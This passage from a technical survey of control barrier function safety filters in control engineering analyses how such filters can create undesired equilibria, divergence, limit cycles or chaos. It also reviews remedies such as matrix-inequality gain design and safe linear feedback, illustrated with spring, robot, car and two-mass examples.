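A single positive real eigenvalue λ is also enough for unbounded trajectories. Its eigenvector v is parallel to the boundary, so the half-lines p + e^(λt)v and p − e^(λt)v both lie in the boundary and solve the active-mode equation. The margin η changes linearly along v, with nonzero slope, because otherwise v would be a growing direction of the nominal loop, which has none. On one of the half-lines, η therefore eventually becomes and stays negative. From then on, that half-line is a true trajectory of the filtered system, and it goes to infinity with h equal to zero.

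Together, the two results imply that with two positive real eigenvalues there is no second equilibrium, yet unbounded trajectories exist. An example is the plant x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = x₃ and x₃′ = −x₁ − 3x₂ − 3x₃ + u with zero nominal input, which puts all three nominal eigenvalues at −1, and the constraint h = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 1. The invariant zeros are 1 and 2. From (0.5, 1, 1) the filtered state follows (e^t − 0.5, e^t, e^t) along the boundary, although the origin is the only equilibrium. A search for undesired equilibria would therefore not reveal this trajectory.

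With one input, the filter does not cause the divergence. A positive real invariant zero z guarantees a vector q of the kind described above, so from some safe starting states the trajectory diverges under every safe controller. Preventing this requires a different constraint, a restricted set of starting states or another actuator.

With several inputs, the filter and the nominal controller can be responsible for unbounded growth. An example is the earlier robot with nominal controller u = (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂), now confined to the half-plane x₁ ≥ −1 instead of a disc. At the starting point (−1, −1), the nominal velocity is (−3, −1). With equal weights, the filter sets the first component to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The robot then slides along the boundary with x₂′ = 2 + 3x₂, so x₂ = −2/3 − e^(3t)/3, which decreases without bound. The controller u = −x would have taken the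 robot safely from the same point to the goal in a straight line.

### When the origin attracts every state

If Ã is Hurwitz, the filter adds no equilibrium, and the state would settle if the system stayed in either mode. But the filtered system switches between the two modes, and switching can still make the state grow even when both are stable.

Mestres and colleagues exclude this with a common quadratic Lyapunov function. This is a function V = xᵀPx, with P positive definite, that decreases along both x′ = A₀x and x′ = Ãx. If one exists, the origin is globally exponentially stable, meaning that every trajectory converges to it at least as fast as some decaying exponential. One can see why by drawing a straight line from the origin to the current state x. Let s be the fraction of the line on which the filter is inactive. Because the velocity is continuous and has a constant slope on each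 side of the switching surface,

x′ = (sA₀ + (1 − s)Ã)x.

The rate of change of V is then a weighted average of two negative numbers. The offset b̃ needs no separate treatment because the average already includes it.

Because A₀ and Ã differ by a rank-one matrix, they share a quadratic Lyapunov function if and only if both are Hurwitz and their product A₀Ã has no negative real eigenvalue. A computer can check this condition immediately, and an engineer can also solve matrix inequalities to search for a K that meets it. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, with a roll-rate limit of 0.4 radians per second, a standard optimal controller met the condition without special tuning.

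Passing the test is sufficient for global stability but not necessary. Kiss and colleagues prove that in the plane, a Hurwitz active mode is enough by itself. With three or more state variables, the question remains open when the active mode is Hurwitz but there is no common quadratic Lyapunov function, and when the active mode's only unstable eigenvalues are complex, so that the hidden motion oscillates as it grows. Mestres and colleagues simulated two three-state plants of the second kind with the same gain, and the trajectories converged to the origin in one but were unbounded in the other. A growing oscillation can carry the state back into the region where the filter is inactive and the nominal controller damps the motion, whereas growth along a real eigenvector need not.

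### Several constraints

Real systems usually have more than one constraint. In *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) extend the two-mode analysis to any number of flat constraints, with one mode for each set of constraints that can be active together. They assume that every constraint has relative degree one, that the goal strictly satisfies every constraint, that all constraints share the same gain α, and that the quadratic program has a solution at every safe state. The active constraints must also act on the input independently, so there cannot be more active constraints than inputs.

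Under these assumptions, a mode with m active constraints has an eigenvalue at −α with multiplicity at least m, and its other eigenvalues are all invariant zeros of the active constraints taken jointly. The mode is Hurwitz if and only if all those zeros have negative real parts. This condition does not determine whether the switched system is stable. Any equilibrium the filter adds lies where the boundaries of all its active constraints meet, and any unstable motion is parallel to all of those boundaries.

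That last point matters because the part of the boundary that the state moves along as it diverges may now end. If we add the limit x₂ ≥ −3 to the two-input robot that slid off along x₁ = −1, the unstable mode remains, but the robot gets stuck at the corner (−1, −3), where both constraints are active and both rates are −α. Mousavi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for divergence within a single mode, based on whether the region where that mode holds extends infinitely in the unstable direction. They also give matrix inequalities that are sufficient for global exponential stability or for boundedness.

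The assumption that the program always has a solution is a strong one. Suppose an engineer adds a speed limit, x₂ ≤ 4, to stop the mass on the spring from running away. On the original boundary, the first constraint requires an acceleration of at least 0.5x₂, and the speed constraint with α = 1 allows at most 4 − x₂, so no input satisfies both once the velocity exceeds 8/3.

### Hidden motion in nonlinear plants

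Control theorists call the favourable case minimum phase. A plant is minimum phase with respect to an output if the motion that remains when a controller holds that output at zero is stable. For a linear plant, this means that every invariant zero has a negative real part. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to nonlinear plants and to constraints of any relative degree below the number of state variables.

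The proofs split the state into h with its derivatives and a remaining internal state. A filter only keeps h from going negative, so h and the related functions in the high-order construction can act as nonnegative inputs to the internal state. A CBF meets the minimum-phase condition used in the proofs if some nonnegative feedback of this kind makes an equilibrium of the internal state exponentially stable. For plants with one control input, if the condition holds globally, the internal state is stable enough and the smallest CBF gain is large enough, then some admissible control input keeps the whole state bounded.

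This condition is sufficient for a good input to exist, but Choi and colleagues state that it does not cover every input that meets the barrier constraint. In particular, it gives no guarantee for a filter that makes the smallest change to an arbitrary nominal command. In their cart-pole simulation, an input that just met the limit on the pole's angle let the cart drift away. An input designed to stabilise the internal state still let the cart drift at a gain of 2, but kept everything bounded at a gain of 10. The theory also assumes unlimited inputs.

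Their linear example has x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = u and x₃′ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃, with the constraint x₁ ≥ 0. Its invariant zero is a. In simulation, the filtered state converged to its target with a = −1, but x₃ diverged with a = 1. When a = 1, divergence is unavoidable from any state with x₃ > x₁, because (x₃ − x₁)′ = (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁ and the constraint keeps 4x₁ nonnegative. When they gave x₃ its own input, the state still diverged under the ordinary filter but stayed bounded under a filter with an added stability condition.

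For linear plants with one input, they state that a CBF meets the condition if and only if the internal dynamics are Hurwitz. This is correct when an unstable eigenvalue is real, but too strong when the instability is oscillatory. For example, q″ = 0.2q′ − q + p describes an oscillation that grows when p = 0. The nonnegative drive p = max(0, −0.6q′) damps it during the half of each cycle when q is falling, and the amplitude shrinks by about 28 percent per cycle. This is consistent with the three-state plant that Mestres and colleagues found to converge despite an unstable complex pair of eigenvalues.

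### A frequency test when nothing is hidden

If the relative degree equals the number of state variables, h and its derivatives determine the whole state, so no internal motion remains. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) studies this case for one flat constraint. The rates of the active mode are −α₁, …, −α_n, regardless of the plant, the nominal controller or the weighting. The active mode is always Hurwitz and the filter never adds an equilibrium, so only switching between the modes can cause instability.

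Their test compares two polynomials. Let P₀(s) be the characteristic polynomial of A₀, whose roots are the nominal eigenvalues, and let φ(s) = (s + α₁)…(s + α_n). Provided that no −αᵢ is a nominal eigenvalue, a common quadratic Lyapunov function exists if and only if

Re[P₀(jω)/φ(jω)] > 0 at every frequency ω,

where j is the imaginary unit. In other words, the phases of the two polynomials must never differ by 90 degrees or more. Engineers call this property positive realness. The test is necessary and sufficient for the Lyapunov function, but only sufficient for global stability.

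Lawan and colleagues apply the test to an example that Marchese and colleagues published in 2025. A weak spring joins two one-kilogram masses, the control force acts on the second, and the constraint limits the position of the first. The relative degree is four, and all four CBF gains have the same value α. With a standard optimal nominal controller, the test's condition holds for α up to 0.914. In simulations from one starting state, the masses settled quickly at α = 0.8, settled after a long oscillation at α = 2, and diverged at α = 4. The masses diverged once α reached about 3.25, so the test rules out a wide range of gains that worked in those simulations.

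At α = 4, the nominal controller's largest feedback gain is about 3, while the filter, when active, applies gains of up to 2,544. Each intervention therefore pushes the masses hard, and the nominal controller is too weak to settle them before the next one. Raising the CBF gain keeps the state bounded when the obstacle is compact, but it destabilises this system.

A system with only two state variables can fail the test and still be stable. One example is the spring with 2ζ = 0.1, both CBF gains equal to 2, and a limit on its position instead of the earlier constraint. At ω = 1.5 the real part is negative, so no common quadratic Lyapunov function exists. Kiss and colleagues nevertheless prove that the origin is globally exponentially stable for such a planar plant at every pair of positive gains.

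## Phase-plane and numerical cases: partial recovery, oscillation and chaos

An engineer cannot tell from the equilibria alone which starting states reach the goal. With the constraint h = −0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1, the mass on a spring has a stable goal at the origin and a saddle at (2, 0) for every gain, but the set of states that return to the goal depends strongly on the gain. For a plant with two state variables, one can draw this set in the phase plane, where the axes are the two variables (here position and velocity) and every trajectory is a curve. Kiss and colleagues determine this set for all planar linear plants that reduce to this spring.

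### A limit on the speed of return

Twelve numbers describe a filtered system of this class. In spring form, with zero nominal input and a suitable unit of time, it reads

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − 2ζx₂ + u, h = kx₁ + x₂ + d,

and only three parameters matter: the damping ratio ζ, the number k and the CBF gain α. The damping ratio measures how fast the nominal motion loses energy. Below 1 the mass oscillates about the goal (the loop is underdamped), and from 1 upwards it does not. The number k is minus the constraint's invariant zero, divided by the natural frequency of the nominal loop. The offset d only sets the scale, because doubling both d and the starting state doubles the whole trajectory.

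The constraint x₂ ≥ −d − kx₁ limits how fast the mass can move left, and therefore how fast it can return to the goal from the right. If k is positive, the permitted return speed grows with distance from the goal. If k is zero, it equals d everywhere. If k is negative, it shrinks with distance and reaches zero at the saddle, x₁ = −d/k. Farther out, the mass has to keep moving away from the goal.

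While the filter is active, the acceleration of the mass is

x₂′ = −kαx₁ − (k + α)x₂ − αd,

so the filter in effect replaces the spring with one of stiffness kα and the damper with one of strength k + α. For positive k both numbers are positive. Kiss and colleagues build an energy function that decreases in both modes, and it follows that the goal is globally exponentially stable for every gain. For k = 0 the mass still returns from everywhere, but not exponentially. From far to the right it comes back at the constant speed d, so the return time grows in proportion to the distance.

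### Three kinds of border

When k is negative, the substitute spring pushes outwards. If α is also smaller than −k, the substitute damper has a negative coefficient and adds energy to the motion each time the filter intervenes. The nominal damper removes energy between interventions, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Kiss and colleagues prove that an underdamped loop has exactly one transition gain, which lies between 0 and −k. Below it, the region of attraction is the inside of an unstable periodic orbit, a trajectory that closes on itself. The orbit is unstable because trajectories that start just inside it spiral in to the goal, while those that start just outside move away. As the gain rises, the orbit grows until it touches the saddle. At the transition gain it becomes a homoclinic loop, a trajectory that leaves an equilibrium and returns to the same one. Above the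 transition gain there is no closed curve, and the saddle's stable manifold forms the border. In all three cases, a trajectory that starts beyond the border runs off to infinity while h tends to zero, and it stays safe if it started safe.

To find the transition gain, one can follow the loop once round. Along any nominal trajectory the quantity E = x₁² + 2ζx₁x₂ + x₂² shrinks as e^(−2ζt). The loop leaves the saddle along the boundary h = 0, and the filter switches off where E = d²/D(k), with D(s) = s² − 2ζs + 1. The nominal motion must then carry the state to the one point from which the active mode leads back into the saddle, where E = α²d²/(k²D(α)). The loop therefore closes when

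α²D(k) / (k²D(α)) = e^(−2ζT),

where T is the time the nominal motion takes between the two points. For ζ = 0.1 and k = −0.5 the solution is α = 0.2955, with T about 3.9.

That case is the earlier spring with light damping. With d = 1, a mass at rest is safe at any position up to x₁ = 2. Solving the equations of both modes gives the positions from which a mass released at rest returns:

| CBF gain | Border of the region of attraction | Release positions that return |
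|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | unstable periodic orbit | −0.44 to 0.81 |
| 0.2955 | homoclinic loop | −0.70 to 2 |
| 0.45 | stable manifold of the saddle | −1.03 to 2 |
| very large | stable manifold of the saddle | approaches −2.74 to 2 |

A mass released too far to the left swings through the goal and arrives on the right with too much speed. The filter cannot brake that swing, because here it only raises the acceleration. The figure of −2.74 is the release point from which the unfiltered mass swings to exactly x₁ = 2, so no gain can do better with this nominal controller, although a nominal controller that braked earlier could.

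The filter can also prevent a recovery that would have been safe without it. Released from x₁ = −1, the unfiltered mass satisfies the constraint all the way back to the goal. With a gain of 0.2955, the filter intervenes because h is falling faster than the condition allows, and the mass diverges, whereas with a gain of 0.45 it returns. A small gain makes the filter act well before the boundary, which seems cautious, but for negative k each early intervention pushes the mass outwards.

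More damping lowers the transition gain, which falls to zero as ζ approaches 1. For ζ ≥ 1, the stable manifold borders the region of attraction at every gain. The safe part of that region can extend to infinity, provided that α is at least the slower of the two nominal decay rates. This rate is 0.54 for ζ = 1.2, and with k = −0.5 the safe part is unbounded at α = 1 but bounded at α = 0.3. For an underdamped loop, the safe part is bounded at every gain because a large enough swing always brings the state to the boundary too far out to recover.

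### A car that keeps its sideslip limit and loses its yaw rate

The same theorem applies to the car mentioned earlier, whose filter limits the sideslip angle. Kiss and colleagues use the constant-speed bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one and assumes tyre forces are proportional to slip. The parameters are those of P1, a 1,725-kilogram test car with electronic steering. The state is the sideslip angle β and the yaw rate r, which is the speed at which the car rotates about its vertical axis. The input is the front steering angle. In the model, the car settles into straight driving by itself at every speed, so the nominal steering command is zero. The filter steers only to keep β at or below 2 degrees, with a gain of 2 per second.

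At speed V, the invariant zero of this constraint is

z = (amV² − bC(a + b)) / (JV),

where m is the mass, a and b are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, C is the cornering stiffness of the rear tyres, and J is the car's moment of inertia in yaw. It changes sign at 12.9 metres per second, about 46 kilometres per hour. To hold β down, the filter steers in the negative direction, which also makes the yaw rate more negative, and a negative yaw rate raises β again. Below 12.9 metres per second the tyres damp the yaw faster than this loop builds it up, and above that speed they do not.

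At 10 metres per second, z is −11.9 per second, and the car returns to straight driving from every safe state without exceeding the sideslip limit. At 30 metres per second, z is +43.8 per second, which gives k = −5.13 with a damping ratio of 0.711. The filter then creates a saddle at the sideslip limit. This saddle is a steady turn at 0.63 g, with a yaw rate of −11.9 degrees per second and the front wheels at −2.3 degrees. The transition gain is only 0.155 per second, so at a gain of 2 the saddle's stable manifold separates the states that recover from those that don't. Starting from zero sideslip, the car recovers only if its initial yaw rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, β still never exceeds 2 degrees, but the steering angle and yaw rate grow without bound.

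Most of the lost range on the negative side is due to the filter. The same equations show that without the filter, a car starting from zero sideslip keeps its sideslip below 2 degrees for initial yaw rates down to about −39 degrees per second, and then straightens out. At −10 degrees per second, its sideslip would peak at about half a degree. But the sideslip initially rises at 9.7 degrees per second and the barrier condition allows only 4, so the filter steers against it and starts the growth in yaw. With a gain of 10 per second, the filter would not intervene from this start. For initial yaw rates above 29 degrees per second, the filter first acts while the sideslip is negative and rising back towards zero, still well away from the limit.

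These results come from calculations with a linear model, not road tests. At a growth rate of 43.8 per second, a deviation in yaw rate doubles about every 16 milliseconds, so a real steering actuator would reach its limit almost at once and the tyres would stop responding linearly. The model can show that recovery fails, but not what the car would do next. Kiss and colleagues recommend a simple check of the sign of the constraint's zero over the whole operating range before relying on a filter for recovery.

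### Why a high gain removes loops in the plane

For the lightly damped spring, any gain above 0.2955 excludes periodic orbits. Mestres and colleagues prove a more general result for nonlinear control-affine plants with two state variables. They assume their usual favourable conditions and an unsafe set made up of finitely many pieces. Above some gain, the filtered system then has no limit cycle (an isolated periodic orbit) in the safe set, and every bounded trajectory that starts there converges to an equilibrium.

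Their proof uses the fact that a closed curve in the plane has an inside and an outside. Suppose a periodic orbit surrounds the goal but none of the unsafe set. Some nominal trajectory starts on the boundary of the safe set, outside the orbit, and runs to the goal through the interior of the safe set. If the gain is high enough, the filter never acts along this trajectory, so it is also a trajectory of the filtered system. It must cross the periodic orbit to reach the goal, but two trajectories of the same system cannot cross. For an orbit that surrounds an obstacle, the proof follows a nominal trajectory backwards in time from the obstacle's surface until it reaches another obstacle or infinity. This trajectory also crosses the orbit, which gives the same contradiction. An orbit that surrounds neither the goal nor an obstacle is impossible because every periodic orbit in the plane encloses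 an equilibrium.

The qualifier "bounded" is needed because states beyond the new border of the region of attraction still diverge, even though raising the spring's gain past 0.2955 removes the periodic orbit and enlarges the region. The general theorem gives no formula for the gain, but for the planar linear plant one can find it by solving the transition equation.

### Oscillation with three or more state variables

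A closed curve does not divide three-dimensional space into an inside and an outside, so a trajectory can pass beside it on its way to the goal. The planar proof therefore fails in three dimensions, and its conclusion no longer holds. The evidence consists of constructed examples, which show how an oscillation arises but not how often one occurs in practice. Simulating from many starting states gives an estimate of how much of the state space the oscillation affects, but only for the chosen coefficients.

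The example that Mestres and colleagues solve exactly is the robot and post with one more dimension. The plant is

x₁′ = −x₁, x₂′ = −6x₂ + x₃, x₃′ = −x₂ − 6x₃

before the filter acts, every state variable has its own input, and the obstacle is a ball of radius one centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, every state spirals around the x₁ axis into the origin. With it, there is a trajectory that circles for ever on the far side of the ball, in the plane x₁ = 2.4, at a distance of about 0.92 from the axis. The whole orbit lies on the boundary of the safe set, where the gain and the choice of h have no effect on the motion, so it exists for every valid CBF of that set and every gain.

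If we ignore the rotation, each slice through the axis is the earlier post example with gains 1 and 6, which has a trap behind the post and a saddle on either side of it. Turning the slice about the axis spreads the two saddles into a ring, and the rotation in the plant carries the state round that ring, making it a limit cycle. The ring therefore exists under the same condition as the trap. Like the saddles, it repels along the surface, where a small displacement grows at a rate of 4.2. A state just inside the ring slides to the trap at (3, 0, 0), and one just outside slips off the ball and reaches the goal. Almost no starting state ends up circling, so the limit cycle matters mainly as the boundary of the set of surface states that end in the trap.

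An example by Kiss and colleagues has an attracting limit cycle. The system is a chain x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = x₃ with an input on x₃, nominal eigenvalues of −50, −100 and −150, the constraint h = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 1 and a gain of 5. The active mode has eigenvalues −5, −1 and −2. Both modes are stable and the origin is the only equilibrium, which would be enough for global stability in the plane. In this three-dimensional system, however, every trajectory that Kiss and colleagues computed from outside a narrow region around the origin settled onto the same oscillation.

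In each cycle, the state drifts slowly towards the goal at the rates of the active mode. Just short of the goal, the filter switches off, and the much faster nominal controller brakes by raising x₃ to about 7 within roughly 0.02 time units. The controller would then lower x₃ almost as fast, but h is now about as large as x₃, and the filter prevents h from shrinking faster than at rate 5. The remaining x₃ pushes the state back out to x₁ ≈ 0.155, from where it drifts in again, and the cycle repeats about every 1.3 time units. The two modes have no common quadratic Lyapunov function, so the earlier sufficient test does not guarantee stability. Stability of each mode by itself does not ensure convergence, because the system switches modes before the state can settle.

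*High-Order Control Barrier Functions: Safety can lead to instability*, published by Marchese, Carrasco, Seiler and Zhang in 2025, describes a related failure in a system with four state variables, two masses joined by a weak spring. Again both modes are stable, and the origin is the only equilibrium. In the simulations of Lawan and colleagues, the masses start at rest 5 metres from the target, and the limit on the first mass lies 1 centimetre beyond the target. Later papers describe the example differently. Kiss and colleagues write that the system still oscillates, Mestres and colleagues write that the origin is not globally exponentially stable, and Lawan and colleagues report divergence above a gain of about 3.25, which they say matches the original paper. A growing oscillation fits all three descriptions. Carrasco is an author of both the original paper and the new simulations, so the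 simulations are not a fully independent check.

All of these runs start from the same extreme state. Because the equations scale with the offset d, starting 5 metres away with a margin of 1 centimetre is equivalent to starting 500 metres away with a margin of 1 metre. If the masses start close enough to the target, the filter never acts and they settle at any gain, but the published runs don't show how close that is.

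Raising the gain destabilises the two-mass system, whereas in planar systems a high enough gain removes every limit cycle. The results don't conflict, because the planar theorem covers systems with two state variables and the two-mass system has four, but the advice to raise the gain does not apply there. The gain has no effect on the ring around the ball, sets how quickly the chain is allowed to reduce its excess x₃, and makes each intervention more forceful in the two-mass system as it increases.

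### A chaotic attractor that never breaks the constraint

A filtered system can also behave chaotically. A chaotic attractor is a bounded set that nearby trajectories approach. Trajectories on it that start almost together separate exponentially, so long-range prediction fails. Kiss and colleagues construct one for the same kind of three-state chain, with a gain of 0.45. In their simulation, the separation grows at an average exponential rate of 0.085, doubling about every eight time units. The trajectory repeatedly grazes the boundary but never crosses it.

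The chaos comes from the extra equilibrium that the filter creates on the boundary. This equilibrium attracts trajectories along one direction, at rate 0.45, and repels them in a spiral within the boundary, at rate 0.10. At a gain of 0.4499 there is a homoclinic loop, in which a trajectory spirals out along the boundary, leaves the region where the filter is active, and returns to the same equilibrium along the attracting direction. By Shilnikov's theorem, such a loop produces infinitely many periodic orbits and chaotic motion when the attraction is stronger than the spiral's growth, as it is here.

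This example requires an unstable nominal loop. Its nominal eigenvalues are −0.35 ± 0.94i and +0.55, so almost every trajectory diverges without the filter. If the nominal loop is stable and the goal is strictly safe, the filter adds an isolated equilibrium only if the active mode has an odd number of positive real eigenvalues. A three-state chain has only two eigenvalues besides −α, so one must be positive and real. The other is then also real, and the equilibrium cannot repel in a spiral. With four states, a positive real eigenvalue can coexist with a complex pair, so this counting argument no longer excludes a spiral. Even for three states, the argument rules out only this route to chaos, and Kiss and colleagues leave a full classification of that case to later work.

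## Simulated designs that remove or weaken unwanted equilibria

If the nominal controller drives the system to the goal from every state, then traps, runaway trajectories and oscillations can arise only where the filter changes the controller's command. Some designs therefore keep the filter inactive. Others let the filter act but change the nominal controller, the weighting or the optimisation program so that the system still reaches the goal.

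### A safe set that needs no remedy

If the barrier function is h = c − V, where V is a Lyapunov function of the nominal loop, the filter never has to act inside the safe set, because the nominal CBF margin η = −V′ + α(c − V) is nonnegative there. If V decays at a known rate, V′ ≤ −λV, then η ≥ αc + (λ − α)V, and any gain α up to λ keeps the filter inactive outside the set as well.

Such a set is often much smaller than the set of safe states. For the robot with u = −x and a post of radius one at (2, 0), the largest disc around the goal that misses the post has radius one. For the lightly damped spring with h = −0.5x₁ + x₂ + 1, the energy x₁² + x₂² never rises, and the largest disc around the goal inside the safe half-plane has radius 0.89, so a mass released at rest within 0.89 of the goal returns to it. The ordinary filter returns the mass from a wider range of positions than this with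 a gain of 0.45, but from a narrower range with a gain of 0.2.

### Repairing programs that combine a Lyapunov and a barrier condition

The older program, which combines a softened Lyapunov condition with the barrier condition, can create traps on the boundary of the safe set and extra equilibria inside it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada identified the traps and proposed a remedy in a 2020 paper. Tan and Dimarogonas describe the remedy as an extra barrier constraint in the program. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) describes it as a rotating Lyapunov function, for a single convex unsafe set.

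In the earlier example with V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²), rotating V by 90 degrees changes the ratio of the sideways pull to the pull along the axis from six to one sixth. That is well below the threshold for a trap, so the point behind the obstacle becomes a saddle.

Tan and Dimarogonas object that the 2020 paper assumes, without proving, that the enlarged program has a solution. The objection is serious because every extra hard constraint rules out some inputs. If no input remains at some state, the program returns no command, and neither safety nor convergence is guaranteed.

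Their own modification adds no constraint. They first choose a nominal controller u_nom that already makes V decrease at the required rate; a standard formula gives one. They then write u = u_nom + u′ and use the program to compute only u′, so it penalises departures from a stabilising command rather than all control effort. Under the original program, the plant x′ = x + u with V = x²/2 settled at ±√(2/p). With u_nom = −2x, the plant becomes x′ = −x + u′. V then falls fast enough with u′ = 0, and the state decays to zero for every slack penalty p.

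In the general case, the new drift f′ = f + g·u_nom would have to equal pγ(V)ggᵀ∇V at any interior equilibrium. Away from the goal, multiplying both sides by ∇Vᵀ gives a negative left side, because V decreases under u_nom, and a nonnegative right side, so no interior equilibrium exists there. The same argument excludes boundary equilibria at points where the input has no effect on h. Under a mild regularity condition, the safe set also stays invariant and the goal is locally asymptotically stable.

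The modification was tested on a second-order robot, x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = x₁ + u, whose state had to stay inside an ellipse around the goal. Under the original program, the robot stopped on the boundary when p = 0.1. For larger p it stopped inside the ellipse, at positions of about ±2.73 for p = 1 and ±0.86 for p = 10. The modified program brought the robot to the goal for every p tested, and an algebraic calculation certified that it does so from every starting state.

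A second test put a round obstacle of radius 2 at (0, 4). The robot could still get stuck at (0, 6), directly behind the obstacle. Tan and Dimarogonas could certify a region of attraction of radius 3.3 around the goal, which does not reach the far side of the obstacle. The modification needs no extra computation at run time, but it leaves the ordinary boundary equilibria in place, and they say that limit cycles remain possible.

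In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, Reis and Aguiar (2024) address those boundary traps by changing the Lyapunov function V. They call V compatible with a barrier function h if the quadratic program has no stable equilibrium except the goal. For the post, this means keeping the sideways pull below the threshold at which a trap appears. They derive compatibility conditions for quadratic V and h, and compute a compatible V from an incompatible one. Their controller then changes V smoothly towards the compatible shape in certain regions of the state space. The method handles several obstacles that do not overlap, but saddle equilibria remain. It applies to linear plants, and to plants without drift whose inputs can move the state in every direction.

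Other remedies for deadlock, in which a system stops short of its goal, have drawbacks. One method perturbs the constraints when the system gets stuck, but Reis and Aguiar warn that this can push the state out of the safe set if it happens on the boundary. For a plain filter around a stabilising controller, every undesired equilibrium is on the boundary, so the system normally gets stuck there. Another method maps complicated obstacles to moving balls, but the map may be hard to compute. Reis and colleagues also describe a method in which a neural network predicts deadlock time and adjusts the barrier condition's gain during operation. Changing that gain can change which states reach an undesired equilibrium, and how soon, but cannot remove the equilibrium.

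A controller can also enforce the Lyapunov condition without slack, provided it never conflicts with the safety condition. Choi and colleagues show that their minimum-phase condition supplies a suitable Lyapunov function, so the program without slack always has a solution. This cannot work for every safe state around a bounded obstacle if the controller is continuous, because no continuous controller can bring all of those states to the goal.

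### Choosing a nominal gain that suits the filter

For a linear plant with a flat constraint, an engineer need not test a given gain K for a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx common to both modes, but can search for K and P together. The obstacle is that the Lyapunov inequalities contain products of the two unknowns. In their paper on linear plants, Mestres and colleagues remove these products with the substitution Q = P⁻¹ and Y = −KQ, which gives

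AQ + QAᵀ + BY + YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0,

ÂQ + QÂᵀ + B̂Y + YᵀB̂ᵀ ≺ 0.

The symbol ≺ 0 means negative definite, and Â and B̂ describe the plant with the filter active. Both conditions are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve. They have a solution with Q positive definite if and only if some linear nominal gain gives both modes a common quadratic Lyapunov function. If the solver finds no solution, no linear nominal gain gives such a function, although the filtered loop may still be stable.

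With a single input, B̂ is zero, so the second inequality requires the active mode to be stable by itself, whatever the nominal gain. The method therefore does not work for the spring whose constraint has an invariant zero of 0.5. If all invariant zeros have negative real parts, a solution always exists, because the designer can make the two modes identical by giving the nominal controller the same gain that the filter applies when active.

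The aircraft simulation in that paper does not test this search, because its standard optimal gain already met the stability condition. It therefore gives little evidence of what the inequalities would produce on a harder problem.

### Linear feedback that never triggers the filter

Making the two modes coincide removes the switching altogether. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback*, find every linear controller that satisfies the barrier condition at all states. For a constraint h = cᵀx + d of relative degree one, inserting u = −Kx into the condition gives

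[cᵀ(A + αI) − cᵀBK]x + αd ≥ 0 for every x.

A linear expression takes arbitrarily large negative values unless it is identically zero, so the bracket must vanish. In addition, d must be nonnegative, which means the goal must be safe. This leaves h′ = −α(h − d), so the margin h moves exponentially towards its value at the goal, from either side, and the filter never needs to make a correction.

With several inputs, this fixes only part of K. For example, the robot x′ = u had to stay at x₁ ≥ −1 and slid off along the wall under the controller (−5x₁ + 8x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂). The condition forces the first component to be −αx₁ and leaves the second free. Keeping the old second component would still let x₂ grow at rate 3, but replacing it with −x₂ makes the loop stable. In general, a safe and stabilising gain exists only if the remaining inputs can stabilise the motion that the constraint leaves free.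 With one input, none remain to do this, so the loop keeps any unstable invariant zeros.

If the relative degree equals the number of state variables, there are no invariant zeros, and Lawan and colleagues give an explicit gain K* that always works. It places the closed-loop eigenvalues at −α₁, …, −α_n. For a spring with a limit on its position, this gain damps the mass so heavily that it cannot overshoot the limit from any state in the guaranteed set. The design restores stability in the two-mass example, where the ordinary filter led to divergence.

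The drawback is greater control effort. If all the CBF gains are multiplied by the same factor, K* grows roughly as the nth power of that factor, where n is the number of state variables. K* is also the gain that the ordinary filter applies when active, so its largest entry in the two-mass system is the 2,544 given earlier when every CBF gain is 4, and about 17 when every CBF gain is 0.8. An actuator with realistic limits could not follow the larger gain for long, and then neither the safety proof nor the stability proof would apply.

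Several constraints can hold at once if they act on the input independently and the goal satisfies all of them. Upper and lower limits on the same variable do not act independently, but they are still compatible if both use the same CBF gains. One weakness is that the condition shapes the motion everywhere, even far from any boundary, where an ordinary filter would leave the nominal controller unchanged. Mestres and colleagues also point out that the best safe controller for a given cost may be nonlinear.

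In return, a linear controller can be designed and analyzed with standard tools. Solving a Riccati equation, the usual method for linear-quadratic control, gives the best gain within the safe class. Standard tools can also bound robustness. In a loop with one input and one output, keeping the peak of the sensitivity function (the amplification of input disturbances) below 2 guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees. Engineers who certify flight controllers rely on such margins, which are normally defined for linear controllers and not for a switching filter.

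### Training the gain through the filter

The matrix methods cover flat constraints but not round obstacles. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres, Dall'Anese and Cortés instead simulate the filtered system and adjust its parameters until the trajectories end near the goal. They train a linear nominal controller, u = −Kx, rather than a neural network. The optimiser changes K, the filter's weighting G and the CBF gain α together, while h stays fixed. The earlier theory suggests that most of the improvement should come from changing K and G.

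The cost of one trajectory is ‖x(T)‖² plus 0.1 times the integral of ‖x(t)‖² up to the final time T. Both terms are larger when the robot gets stuck behind an obstacle. Each iteration simulates trajectories from 512 random starting states in steps of 0.02 time units and differentiates the average cost through the whole simulation. With a single barrier condition, the filter has a closed formula, so the simulation doesn't have to solve a quadratic program at every step.

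A careless update could make the nominal loop unstable, after which the cost may become so large that training never recovers. To prevent this, they search over Q and Y, as in the matrix inequalities above, and require xᵀQ⁻¹x to be a Lyapunov function for the nominal loop throughout training. They convert the matrix conditions into ordinary inequalities Cᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 on the parameters θ, using determinants of the top-left blocks. Each update then satisfies

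Cᵢ(θₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − γδ)Cᵢ(θₖ),

where δ is the step size and γ a positive constant with γδ < 1. This is much the same idea as the CBF condition, applied to the parameters instead of the state: an update may use up at most a fixed fraction of the remaining margin.

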